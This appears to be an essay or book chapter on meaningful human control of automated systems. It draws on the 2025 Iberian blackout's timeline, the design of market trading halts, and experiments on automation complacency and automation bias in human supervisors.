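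A system can respond perfectly to a request and still respond badly to the purpose behind it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, but it also applies to the Texas power grid. A utility could cut demand by exactly the number of megawatts ERCOT requested and still defeat the purpose of the request if the cuts shut off power to the facilities that supply gas to power plants.

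The scale sorts reasons without ranking them. During a blackout, a gas plant, a hospital and a household with a breathing machine all have strong claims to electricity, and there may not be enough for all three. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that their theory doesn't settle such conflicts. Deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral question, so people can agree that tracking is required and still disagree about whether a given system achieves it. This is a smaller problem for public infrastructure than it may seem, because legislatures and regulators exist partly to set such priorities. But philosophers can't certify that a load-shedding scheme is under control until someone with the authority to decide its purpose has done so.

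The word "reason" is also ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, usually a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not anyone has noticed it. An operator who believes that a circuit serves only houses has a motivating reason to cut it. If the circuit also feeds a gas compressor, she has a normative reason not to cut it.

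Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control requires responsiveness to normative reasons. An addict with an irresistible craving responds to motivating reasons, but he lacks control because he can't respond to the facts that count against taking the drug. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* discusses the resulting objection that a system is not under meaningful control if it follows only its user's motivating reasons.

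Recent definitions are nevertheless imprecise on this point. Calvert refers to human reasons and intentions, while Liu and Xu refer to moral intentions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to AI systems that write software, refers to the "relevant and justified reasons or expectations" of the people affected. The same event can meet one definition and fail another. The Texas scheme, for example, followed its operators' intention to cut demand but ignored an important fact about how to do it.

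The normative reading has its own problem if tracking must also identify who is responsible. Utilitarians, for example, hold that if preventing a death is a reason for one person to act, it is equally a reason for everyone else in the same position. An operator, an engineer and a legislator then all share that reason, so a system's response to it doesn't show which of them is responsible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* accepts this objection to any version of the theory that rests responsibility on tracking alone. The simplest solution is to use tracking to test how the system behaves and tracing alone to determine who answers for it. This seems to lose little, since the two questions had separate answers in Texas anyway.

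### One phrase, several aims

Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that people can control AI in various ways, and that useful policies need a careful taxonomy of them. A related complaint is that the phrase "meaningful human control" covers several aims as well as several methods. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own account of the weapons debate supports this, since they list three different objections to autonomous weapons. Machines may be unable to make the distinctions that the laws of war require, so they may commit more wrongs. It may be wrong in principle for a machine to control life and death, however well it performs. And it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible when things go wrong.

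Tracking addresses the worry about wrongs, and tracing addresses the worry about responsibility. Neither does much to answer the objection in principle. Someone who believes that no machine should ever decide who loses life-saving electricity will still object even if a relay perfectly tracks the regulator's reasons.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* divides the requirement into smaller parts, which partly provides the taxonomy Davidovic wants. People and institutions should control the mission's purpose, its operating boundaries, the classifications that matter morally, escalation, intervention where feasible, and later review. A utility could use this list to state which parts it has and which it lacks. That would be more informative than declaring that its grid is under meaningful human control.

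### Is control needed where a system is reliably safe?

Calvert reports a version, by the engineer Mary Cummings, of the argument that human control may seem pointless or even harmful when a machine does the job better. People make mistakes with automation, and automated systems outperform them at various tasks. In her view, systems that outperform people should be certified to take over those tasks. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of human control, because the certifier takes on a role in the chain of responsibility and the machine must still respond to human reasons. The reply is persuasive if certifiers can test what they certify, but Calvert notes that engineers have no established methods for rigorously testing such systems.

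The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) says in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems* that arguably all systems should be used only if people meaningfully control them. But he rejects the demand that people exercise this control at the moment of action, and he defends weapons that nobody can override after launch. He borrows a distinction between the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. For Wood, control requires people in the policy loop who understand the machine's weaknesses and limit its use accordingly.

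He also does not think a machine's reliability can be judged by looking at the machine alone. In an earlier article, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, he criticises opponents of autonomous weapons for judging it this way.

Wood agrees with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that nobody has to approve each action, but he objects to tracking, using a thermostat as his example. He sets his office to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and the thermostat keeps it there. A colleague then visits whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous. This gives Wood a moral reason to raise the temperature, which the thermostat cannot detect. He also imagines a thermostat that has learned to estimate how warm he feels, and that cools the room because he is wearing a thick sweater. Wood argues that he controls the thermostat in both cases, and that if the colleague falls ill, it is because Wood forgot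 about him.

This is a strong objection to any theory that requires the machine itself to grasp moral reasons, but it isn't clear that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold one. They use "system" to mean the operators and interfaces as well as the device. They also accept that the unlawful commander's weapon is under control, although it doesn't respond to many important moral reasons. They could say that the thermostat tracks its owner's wish for a comfortable room, and that the harm to the colleague traces to the owner.

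Still, the two approaches describe failures differently. On Wood's account, the load-shedding scheme in Texas seems to have been under control but used carelessly. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, it seems to have been partly out of control, because it could not respond to a fact that mattered. Their description seems more useful because it directs attention to the list of circuits, which someone can correct, rather than to carelessness, which is harder to locate. Wood's own standard also points to the list. He requires users to know a system well enough to reasonably foresee its effects, and the operators who ordered the cuts were in no position to foresee the loss of gas.

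Wood also distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has decided, from "will-offloading" systems, which make recommendations to which the person simply defers. He argues that a person who approves every recommendation of an AI adviser may have less control than one who launches an autonomous weapon after carefully choosing its limits. If he is right, the advisory tools that grid companies now favour do not necessarily preserve more human control than automatic relays.

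His argument applies only partly to infrastructure. He assumes that users act in good faith, and he excludes systems that keep learning in the field, so his argument would not cover a grid controller that keeps adjusting itself to new data. He also says that responsible use requires narrow limits on where and for how long a weapon operates. A relay can stay in service for years, much longer than a weapon's mission, which may last an hour. The setting behind the 1965 blackout was out of date by the time of the failure, so people who rely on the policy loop have to keep returning to it.

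### Checking the conditions in practice

Regulators need a test of control they can apply, and several researchers have tried to make tracking and tracing measurable, mostly for cars. Calvert describes an earlier method for automated driving that identifies the people who could influence a vehicle, assesses how far each can exert meaningful control, and produces a score for tracing. His own framework maps the people around a technology, from its user to its designers, regulators and society at large, and shows how each group can correct the technology. He uses the term "distal updating" for deliberate changes that designers or regulators make to a system or to a person's role in it. A rule requiring utilities to identify critical gas facilities would be an example.

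Calvert concedes that tracking is "more difficult to capture", since someone has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. He considered including energy in his review but left it out because work on meaningful control was further advanced in defence, driving and healthcare.

In 2023, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties for designers to aim at. People should specify in advance the morally significant situations in which the system may operate. People and the machine should have compatible representations of the task and of each other. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the outcome. The system's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their responsibility. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* applies the third property to companies, advising them to assign responsibility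 only where control exists, though it notes that no strong evidence supports this practice.

Other researchers ask the people involved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a study that applied tracking and tracing through interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features. Interviews show what drivers expect of the car and of themselves, but drivers can be wrong about both. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) therefore combines questionnaires with measurements of people's behaviour while they share control with a partly automated car. In one arrangement, the driver gets full authority whenever they turn the wheel against the automation.

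These methods suit a car better than a grid, because the driver is present and their behaviour can be recorded. The people who matter most for load shedding may have chosen the settings years earlier, in another building.

For fixed-rule equipment, however, an engineer can check tracking fairly directly. The settings show what a relay would do at any given frequency. A utility can also check before winter whom each circuit on its list serves, which would have protected the Texas gas facilities. A learned controller has no such rule to read, so testers have to observe what it does in many situations. The wolf classifier would have passed any test in which only the wolves stood in snow. Tests of a grid controller would likewise have to separate conditions that usually occur together, such as cold weather and high demand, to find out which one it responds to.

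## Control over actions faster than human review

A utility has months to check whom each circuit on its load-shedding list serves. Once frequency falls too far, the relays on those circuits act within seconds or less, and nobody has time to check anything. It is natural to conclude that such a machine is outside human control, however carefully someone prepared the list. The reasoning runs:

1. To control an action, a person must be able to review it before it takes effect.
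2. Some actions on public infrastructure take effect sooner than any person could review them.
3. So those actions are outside human control.

The argument is valid, and the second premise is plainly true of the fastest layers of the grid. If the conclusion is true, nobody can have full control of an electricity grid, because no modern grid runs without protective relays. The first premise is doubtful, but before assessing it, it helps to work out how much time people need for review, because "too fast for review" can describe a relay that acts in milliseconds or an emergency that lasts more than a minute.

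### The time margin

The time a person has to spare in an emergency is:

Time margin = T − (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act)

A person with the necessary knowledge and authority can prevent a harm if they have enough time to respond between the first sign they could detect and the point when the harm becomes irreversible. If they need longer than that, they can't prevent it, however alert they are. Requiring their approval then adds no real review and keeps the machine from acting in time.

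The time margin can differ between actions in the same emergency. An operator may have no time to reconnect a piece of equipment but may have had two hours to start another power station.

T is often easy to reconstruct from recordings, but the time people need is harder to establish. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note by a US electricity research institute on the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, provides some of the most useful figures for control rooms. Two utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the work. Both have power plants on the Spanish grid, so they have an interest in who is blamed. According to the note, the software that warns operators which failures their grid could not survive typically runs every five, ten or fifteen minutes, and operators commonly wait between switching actions to see the effect of each one.

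Operators can work faster under pressure. On the morning of the blackout, Spanish operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage, including 24 within one ten-minute period. That is an average of one every 25 seconds, though each action may have taken longer if several people shared the work. According to EPRI, when operators work at this pace, the grid moves away from the state that the software last analysed and may be in danger without the operators knowing.

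These figures describe how a control room works and are not measured reaction times. A person can press a button within about a second of a signal they expect, but an operator who sees a strange voltage reading must first work out what it means.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some of them for up to 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report on the collapse on 20 March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on that report by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first ever to result from overvoltage. The equipment was conventional, and the investigators'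 explanation involves no machine-learning system.

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields around its equipment without delivering any net energy. A surplus raises voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce a surplus, and UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* notes that light loading is expected on a sunny day, when local solar panels meet much of the demand. Reactive power can be absorbed by generators or by shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid to lower voltage.

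In the half hour before the collapse, power flows on the European grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, by 12:32 the swings had subsided and voltages were below 420 kilovolts, the normal upper limit in most of Europe.

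Then large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, regardless of the voltage. When they generated less, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. The higher voltage tripped equipment that connected other plants, so less reactive power was absorbed and the voltage rose further.

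| Time | Event | Seconds since voltages began to rise | Seconds since the first major trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start rising at many points | 0 | |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation | 57 | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz | 76 | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 megawatts start to disconnect in several provinces | 77 | 20 |
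| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | 79 | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | 81 | 24 |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects | 84 | 27 |

Losing synchronism means that generators in one region no longer turn in step with those in another. It is reasonable to treat the blackout as irreversible from that moment, though it may have become so earlier. On that assumption, T was 79 seconds measured from the first rise in voltage and 22 seconds measured from the first major trip.

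If an operator had noticed the rise at once but waited five minutes for a fresh analysis before acting, the time margin would have been 79 − 300, or −221 seconds. An operator who skipped the analysis and worked at the morning's fastest pace could have completed three switching actions before synchronism began to fail. But at 12:32:00 the voltage was still within limits, so there was little reason to rush. If the transformer trip was the first clear warning, even one action at that pace would have come too late, with a margin of 22 − 25, or −3 seconds.

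Some automatic equipment was also too slow. Transformers can adjust the voltage on their lower-voltage side by changing their "tap", the point where the circuit connects to the winding. EPRI puts the usual delay before the first adjustment at 10 to 60 seconds, but voltage at some points rose by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds. High-resolution recordings are missing for many of the devices that tripped early, so the exact cause of the first disconnections remains somewhat uncertain.

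Operators had much more time for other measures. Voltage had been fluctuating widely since about 10:30, and some large customers had already disconnected because of it. In recordings that Endesa supplied to EPRI, Spanish operators discuss a shortage of voltage-controlling generators in the south and say that the market's order of dispatch, which puts cheaper plants first, made it hard to get more. One of the two generators assigned to control voltage in the southwest had become unavailable the night before, and Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had not scheduled a replacement. EPRI also notes that the public reports don't explain why operators left fast-starting hydroelectric plants offline. If starting those plants would have helped, operators had well over an hour to decide to do so.

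### The defence that waited for a person

When the final voltage rise began at 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The other 42 percent could have absorbed reactive power. Operators had disconnected some of these reactors minutes earlier, when the swings pulled the voltage too low, and someone had to decide to reconnect them and then do the switching. ENTSO-E says the remaining capacity could not be connected in time because manual switching takes too long.

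The operators also lacked some information they needed. According to pv magazine, the panel found that operators had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what generators were supplying.

This was a human in the loop in the strict sense, since a reactor did nothing until a person acted. The requirement blocked a protective machine action when it was needed, although people usually defend such requirements as a safeguard against harmful ones.

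It is less clear that automatic switching would have prevented the blackout. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, but some of the unused 42 percent may have been in the wrong place. Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that its reactors worked correctly and that static devices can't replace the continuous voltage control that some generators were required to provide. A reactor is either connected or disconnected, whereas a generator can smoothly adjust how much reactive power it absorbs as voltage changes. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but EPRI, whose funders own generators, agrees that switching many static devices by hand is ineffective for managing fast changes.

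Other countries do use automatic switching. France has it on roughly half of its equipment of this kind. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds, which is unusually long, and 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession. EPRI credits the automatic switching with helping to prevent a collapse.

Power Magazine reports that the panel recommends that grid operators control shunt reactors automatically instead of activating them manually. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes the recommendation more cautiously, saying the panel wants operators to analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. In either version, automation would take a person out of the loop to serve that person's own purpose of keeping the voltage within safe limits.

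### The automatic defences that failed

The Spanish and Portuguese grids also had relays set to shed load without human action when frequency fell too far, and on 28 April they did so. The panel found that these automatic defence plans worked as designed but could not stop the collapse.

Their designers had prepared mainly for a shortage of generation, which makes frequency fall. Iberia had faced a similar shortage on 24 July 2021, when it separated from the rest of the European grid while importing power. Some customers were disconnected, but the peninsula did not black out. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, attributes that incident to poor communication between the emergency services and the grid operator rather than to any fault in running or planning the grid.

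In April 2025 the underlying problem was high voltage. The standard remedy for low frequency is load shedding, which means disconnecting customers. This reduces the load on the lines, which tends to push voltage up, and EPRI thinks it may have made the high voltage worse in this case. The panel concluded that the defence plans were "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse".

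The relays that disconnected power plants are meant to protect equipment, but a disconnection that makes sense for one plant can harm the grid as a whole. The panel found that some relays tripped at voltages below the limits in the applicable rules, and that some tripped instantly when a short delay would have let the spike pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its main network to reach 435 kilovolts, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on when they entered service.

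The manually operated reactors were too slow, and the load-shedding relays were fast enough but designed for a different emergency. When people decide whether to automate a defence, they therefore have to consider its speed, which dangers the automatic rule covers, and what it will do in the others.

### Controlling the rule instead of the act

The first premise of the argument from speed is that a person controls an action only if they can review it before it takes effect. Ordinary cases, such as a household fuse, count against this. A householder who fits a fuse of a certain rating has decided when the current will stop, even though nobody reviews the cutoff before it happens. The householder doesn't seem to lose control of the wiring when the fuse melts, and wouldn't seem to gain control by replacing the fuse with a switch and monitoring the wiring themselves.

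The fuse example suggests a weaker premise, that a person must be able to review either the action or the rule that produces it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and also Wood, allow in this way for control over machines that nobody supervises moment by moment. On this premise, the conclusion no longer follows for a relay whose settings engineers had months to examine.

One objection is that people can write rules only for situations they foresee. A person reviewing an action can notice that a case is unusual, while a relay responds only to the quantity it measures. The Iberian defence plans seem to be an example, since no earlier European blackout had come from overvoltage. The rules for classifying incidents were also written for slower events. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, records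 that Spanish voltage stayed above 110 percent of its reference level for 16 seconds. The European incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only after more than 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids did not qualify.

The objection shows that control through rules has limits, but human review of each action has the same limits. The operators on duty had not foreseen this failure either, and they had about a minute to understand it. People also find unforeseen situations hard to handle when they have less time than review requires.

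People can also revise rules or limit the conditions under which they apply. The panel recommends that defence plans respond to rapid voltage changes, that operators check protection settings, and that renewable plants control voltage actively wherever possible. Automatic reactor switching needs a limit on when it applies, because reactors on a weak network can switch on and off repeatedly, making the voltage swing each time. Grid operators therefore commonly turn the automatic control off while they restore power after a blackout. Manual control is sensible during restoration, even though it was too slow at 12:33.

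A revised rule can prevent a failure only if it takes effect first, so the time margin also applies to the people who make the rules. For them, T runs from the first warning until the failure that a better rule would have prevented, and the time to act includes consultation, regulation and new equipment. In Spain, excessive voltage had been disconnecting power plants and customers for several years before the blackout. On 22 April, six days before the blackout and too late to rewrite a grid code, voltage in the southwest rose by around 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes and passed 440 kilovolts at some points. According to EPRI, almost all grids with large amounts of renewable generation stopped using fixed-proportion reactive power ten to twenty years ago. The rule-makers' margin was therefore probably positive, but they did not change the rules in time.

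Meanwhile the grid had changed. In March 2025 Spain's intraday electricity market moved from hourly to 15-minute trading periods, and on the morning of the blackout some renewable plants were rapidly changing their output as prices moved above and below zero. A rule that suited a grid with steadier flows may not suit one whose flows change this quickly, even if the equipment is the same. Control through rules therefore needs someone whose job is to notice such changes.

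This kind of control is harder with a learned controller, which has no threshold that engineers can read. They can limit its outputs, test it and retrain it, but they cannot always say which rule they have approved. When a learned system acts too fast for human review, people therefore control it only as far as they can predict what it will do within its limits.

### Slowing the system to human speed

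People could also slow the machines down enough to review their actions.

Some financial markets have automatic safeguards that pause trading. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss, while automated programs carried out much of the trading. According to the US market regulators' joint report, an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds in a major futures contract, a bet on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

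Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Under later rules, trading in a share generally stops for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. Regulators also tightened an older market-wide safeguard, so that a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 at most times of day stops trading for 15 minutes. This safeguard stopped trading four times in March 2020.

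A 15-minute pause gives traders time to check their programs and find out what has happened, but pauses can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, more than a thousand pauses interrupted US trading, which made it difficult to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. In January 2016, China suspended a new rule for market-wide halts after four trading days, because the prospect of a halt seemed to make investors rush to sell.

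Trading halts don't support the first premise, however. Nobody reviews a halt before it takes effect, because the price fall it is meant to stop would be over by then. The exchange sets a threshold in advance, and a machine applies it. So even the standard way of making time for human review depends on people controlling the rule for halts rather than each halt.

A grid fault cannot be paused the way trading in a share can. When trading stops, shareholders still own their shares, and no new market price appears until trading resumes. On a grid, any imbalance between supply and demand keeps changing the frequency while people deliberate, and a short circuit keeps heating and damaging equipment until something disconnects it. Switching off the whole grid to gain time would cause the blackout that engineers are trying to avoid.

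Engineers can slow some of the changes that lead up to a fault. Denmark, for instance, limits changes in a generator's output to between 1 and 20 percent of its capacity per minute, depending on the type of generator. Spain had no uniform limit at the time of the blackout, and the panel recommends smoothing out rapid changes. Larger reserves of reactive power would also help the grid absorb a disturbance before its voltage reaches the point where plants disconnect.

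Other ways of slowing a grid work only against particular failures. For example, adding more heavy rotating generators slows a fall in frequency. But according to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations show that Spain and Portugal would still have lost synchronism with more of these generators, because the disconnections cascaded too quickly.

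## Complacency and automation bias in people who supervise machines

Slowing a machine down gives its supervisor more time, but this helps only if the supervisor notices that something is wrong. Experiments since the early 1990s suggest that people notice fewer of a machine's failures once they are used to it working. This is a problem for infrastructure, where engineers spend years making automation dependable and then ask someone to watch for failures.

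### Two kinds of over-reliance

Automation complacency is a person's failure to adequately monitor an automated system they expect to work. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or failing to act because it gave none, despite other available evidence to the contrary. A dispatcher who stops looking at line temperatures because the software has always raised the alarm is complacent, even if nothing overheats. A dispatcher shows automation bias if they see a dangerous temperature but believe the software when it reports no problem.

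Researchers also distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't signal it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. FirstEnergy's operators made errors of omission in 2003, when their alarms were silent and they discounted calls reporting signs of trouble.

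Complacency and automation bias can both produce an omission, so researchers don't all distinguish them in the same way. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use missing advice to study complacency and incorrect advice to study automation bias. This works in a laboratory, but after a real accident an investigator may know only that the operator did nothing, without knowing whether the operator saw the contrary evidence and dismissed it or never saw it.

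Complacency is a separate problem from fatigue and the vigilance decrement, because a rested operator at the start of a shift can still be complacent. Fatigue makes people monitor badly whatever they expect of the machine. The vigilance decrement is the fall in people's ability to detect rare events during a long watch, and researchers have measured it in semi-automated train operation and industrial process control.

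Justified trust is hard to distinguish from complacency. A supervisor's trust is justified if they check the machine as often as its record, the stakes and their other duties warrant. They will still miss some failures because nobody can watch everything at once, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency.

### The founding experiments

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

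After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the constant automation was consistently poor, so the problem seems to be partly that people get used to a steady machine, even a poor one. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

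The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 comparing people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes it in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges that sometimes moved into a red zone. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

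Of the 100 events that called for a decision, the aid was right about 88, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Participants knew that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with an average of 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each instruction was wrong.

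Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid got right and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious its failures are. If each error on those 12 events had mattered twice as much as an error on the other 88, the students would have been better off without the aid. On a power grid, an event that the automation fails to detect could easily matter a thousand times as much as a routine one.

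The participants were students doing a short task for course credit. Their automated aid followed a script and failed far more often than a protective relay or an automatic generation control system does. But rarer failures would probably make the problem worse, since a supervisor who has never seen a machine fail has even less reason to watch it.

### Why attention moves elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, review the experiments and explain both complacency and automation bias mainly by attention. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the person's attention. Each check that finds the machine working seems wasted, so the person shifts attention to tasks where it makes a visible difference. Because failures are rare, this usually does no harm, and the habit grows stronger. Noticing a failure brings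 the person's attention back to the machine, at least for a while.

This also explains the pattern in the 1993 experiment. Repeated changes in the automation prompted users to check it, and participants with no other task had nothing else to attend to.

Automation bias can arise in the same way, because people who have a machine's answer may not look for other evidence. Experiments on automated aids suggest that even people who do look may follow wrong advice, because they check only part of the available information, see the contrary evidence but discount it, or look straight at it without taking it in.

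People may not know afterwards which of these happened. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that they were likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. If control-room operators are similar, investigators should be somewhat cautious about an operator's sincere statement that they checked a display, and should look at any available recordings.

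Young and Stanton propose a different explanation in *Attention and automation*. They argue that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when they have too little to do, rather than being a fixed amount that they divide between tasks. If so, giving an idle supervisor less work would make them supervise worse. The 1993 result seems to count against this, because participants did very well when monitoring was their only task. But their sessions lasted half an hour, much less than a night shift in a control room. Both explanations could be right about different parts of the same job. An operator might neglect the automation during a busy evening because other work is more pressing, then miss a warning at four in the morning because nothing has happened for hours.

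People can be complacent about a machine even when they underestimate its reliability. The students in Skitka's experiment thought, on average, that the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent, and they relied on it anyway. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. So a utility can't solve the problem just by telling its operators how often the software fails. It also has to make clear which checks remain the operators' job and leave them enough time to do them.

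### Instructions, training and a second person

Skitka's report describes a second experiment that tested several obvious remedies on 144 students. Half of the crews were pairs and half were individuals. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told another that they must. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. In addition, half of the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

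| Remedy | Errors of omission | Errors of commission |
|---|---|---|
| A second crew member | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| An order to verify every instruction | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| The word "Verify" on the screen | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Training about the two kinds of error | No significant effect | 2.59 out of 6, against 3.84 with ordinary training |

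Training about automation bias cut errors of commission by about a third, but the trained students still followed more than four in ten of the wrong instructions. It had no measurable effect on errors of omission. This makes sense if attention is the cause, because a trained person can learn to check the gauges when given an instruction, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid misses an event.

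Skitka and colleagues (2000) published the same findings on training and crews in *Automation bias and errors*. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that training does not prevent automation bias, but the experiment found that one kind of training reduced one kind of error.

The failure of the second crew member matters for infrastructure because organisations often respond to an accident by adding another supervisor. In the experiment, both people used the same aid, and the second also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a second supervisor with separate instruments and no other work would help.

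Making people answer for their performance has had mixed results. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in an experiment, it made no significant difference. But pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. These results give little support to the idea that threatening operators with blame makes them more vigilant.

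Experience does not reliably protect people either. Some studies find that less experienced people follow a machine's wrong advice more often. In another, however, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than less experienced ones, perhaps because they had seen the automation work so many times.

### When deferring to the machine is rational

In the experiments, a missed failure counts as the supervisor's mistake, but there is a serious argument that it is often sensible for supervisors to defer. A simple example with hypothetical numbers shows why.

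A machine takes 10,000 actions, one of which is wrong. Its supervisor reviews all of them, catches 90 percent of errors and wrongly objects to 1 percent of correct actions. The expected results are:

Justified objections = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Mistaken objections = 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 100

Chance that any given objection is justified = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9 percent

This supervisor makes about 100 mistaken objections for each justified one, despite performing far better than the students with the aid, who missed about 40 percent of the unannounced events. A supervisor who learned from experience that the machine is almost always right when they object would reasonably begin to doubt their own objections.

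The engineers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers can't infer complacency from missed failures alone, because even an ideal supervisor would miss some failures while looking at something else. Researchers have to show that the real supervisor looked at the automation less often than an ideal supervisor with the same duties would.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this standard to a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. When its developers applied it to earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than people with other kinds of automation, which fits the usual account. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when complacency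 should have made it less efficient. The developers conclude that complacency doesn't explain these participants' poor monitoring.

In the same model, the best way of dividing attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. This also weakens the defence of deferring, because a good record was no reason to look less often, at least in that task. The result may not hold for other tasks, since it depends on the model's penalties for looking and for missing something.

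The harm from each kind of mistake matters just as much in the base-rate example. Objecting does more good than harm if a wrong action does more than about 111 times the damage of a mistaken objection. If an objection delays a switching step by a minute and a wrong step could black out a city, the supervisor should keep objecting, even though nearly every objection is a mistake. If each objection instead disconnects several thousand homes, the supervisor should usually defer.

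Supervisors also bear most of the consequences of a mistaken objection, since they have to explain the delay and may look foolish. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. The rare undetected error mostly harms the public. It can therefore be rational for each operator to defer on each occasion, even when the public would be better off if they objected.

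Sometimes deferring to the machine is best for everyone. This excuses the supervisor, but the organisation has still lost its safeguard. If the supervisor always agrees with the machine, the one wrong action in 10,000 goes ahead just as it would if nobody were there, and a regulator who counts that person as a layer of protection is mistaken. The EDPS sensibly recommends that organisations treat a system that only advises as if it were acting on its own when people rely heavily on its advice.

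Objections are also less disruptive if reviewers can express doubt without stopping the action. In the example, suppose every objection sends the action to a second reviewer with the same accuracy, and only a second objection stops it. About 101 actions reach the second reviewer, who on average wrongly stops one and rightly stops 0.81. The chance that a stopped action was wrong rises from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, while the share of errors caught falls from 90 to 81 percent. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes, so the second would need to work from separate measurements.

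### People who supervise AI systems

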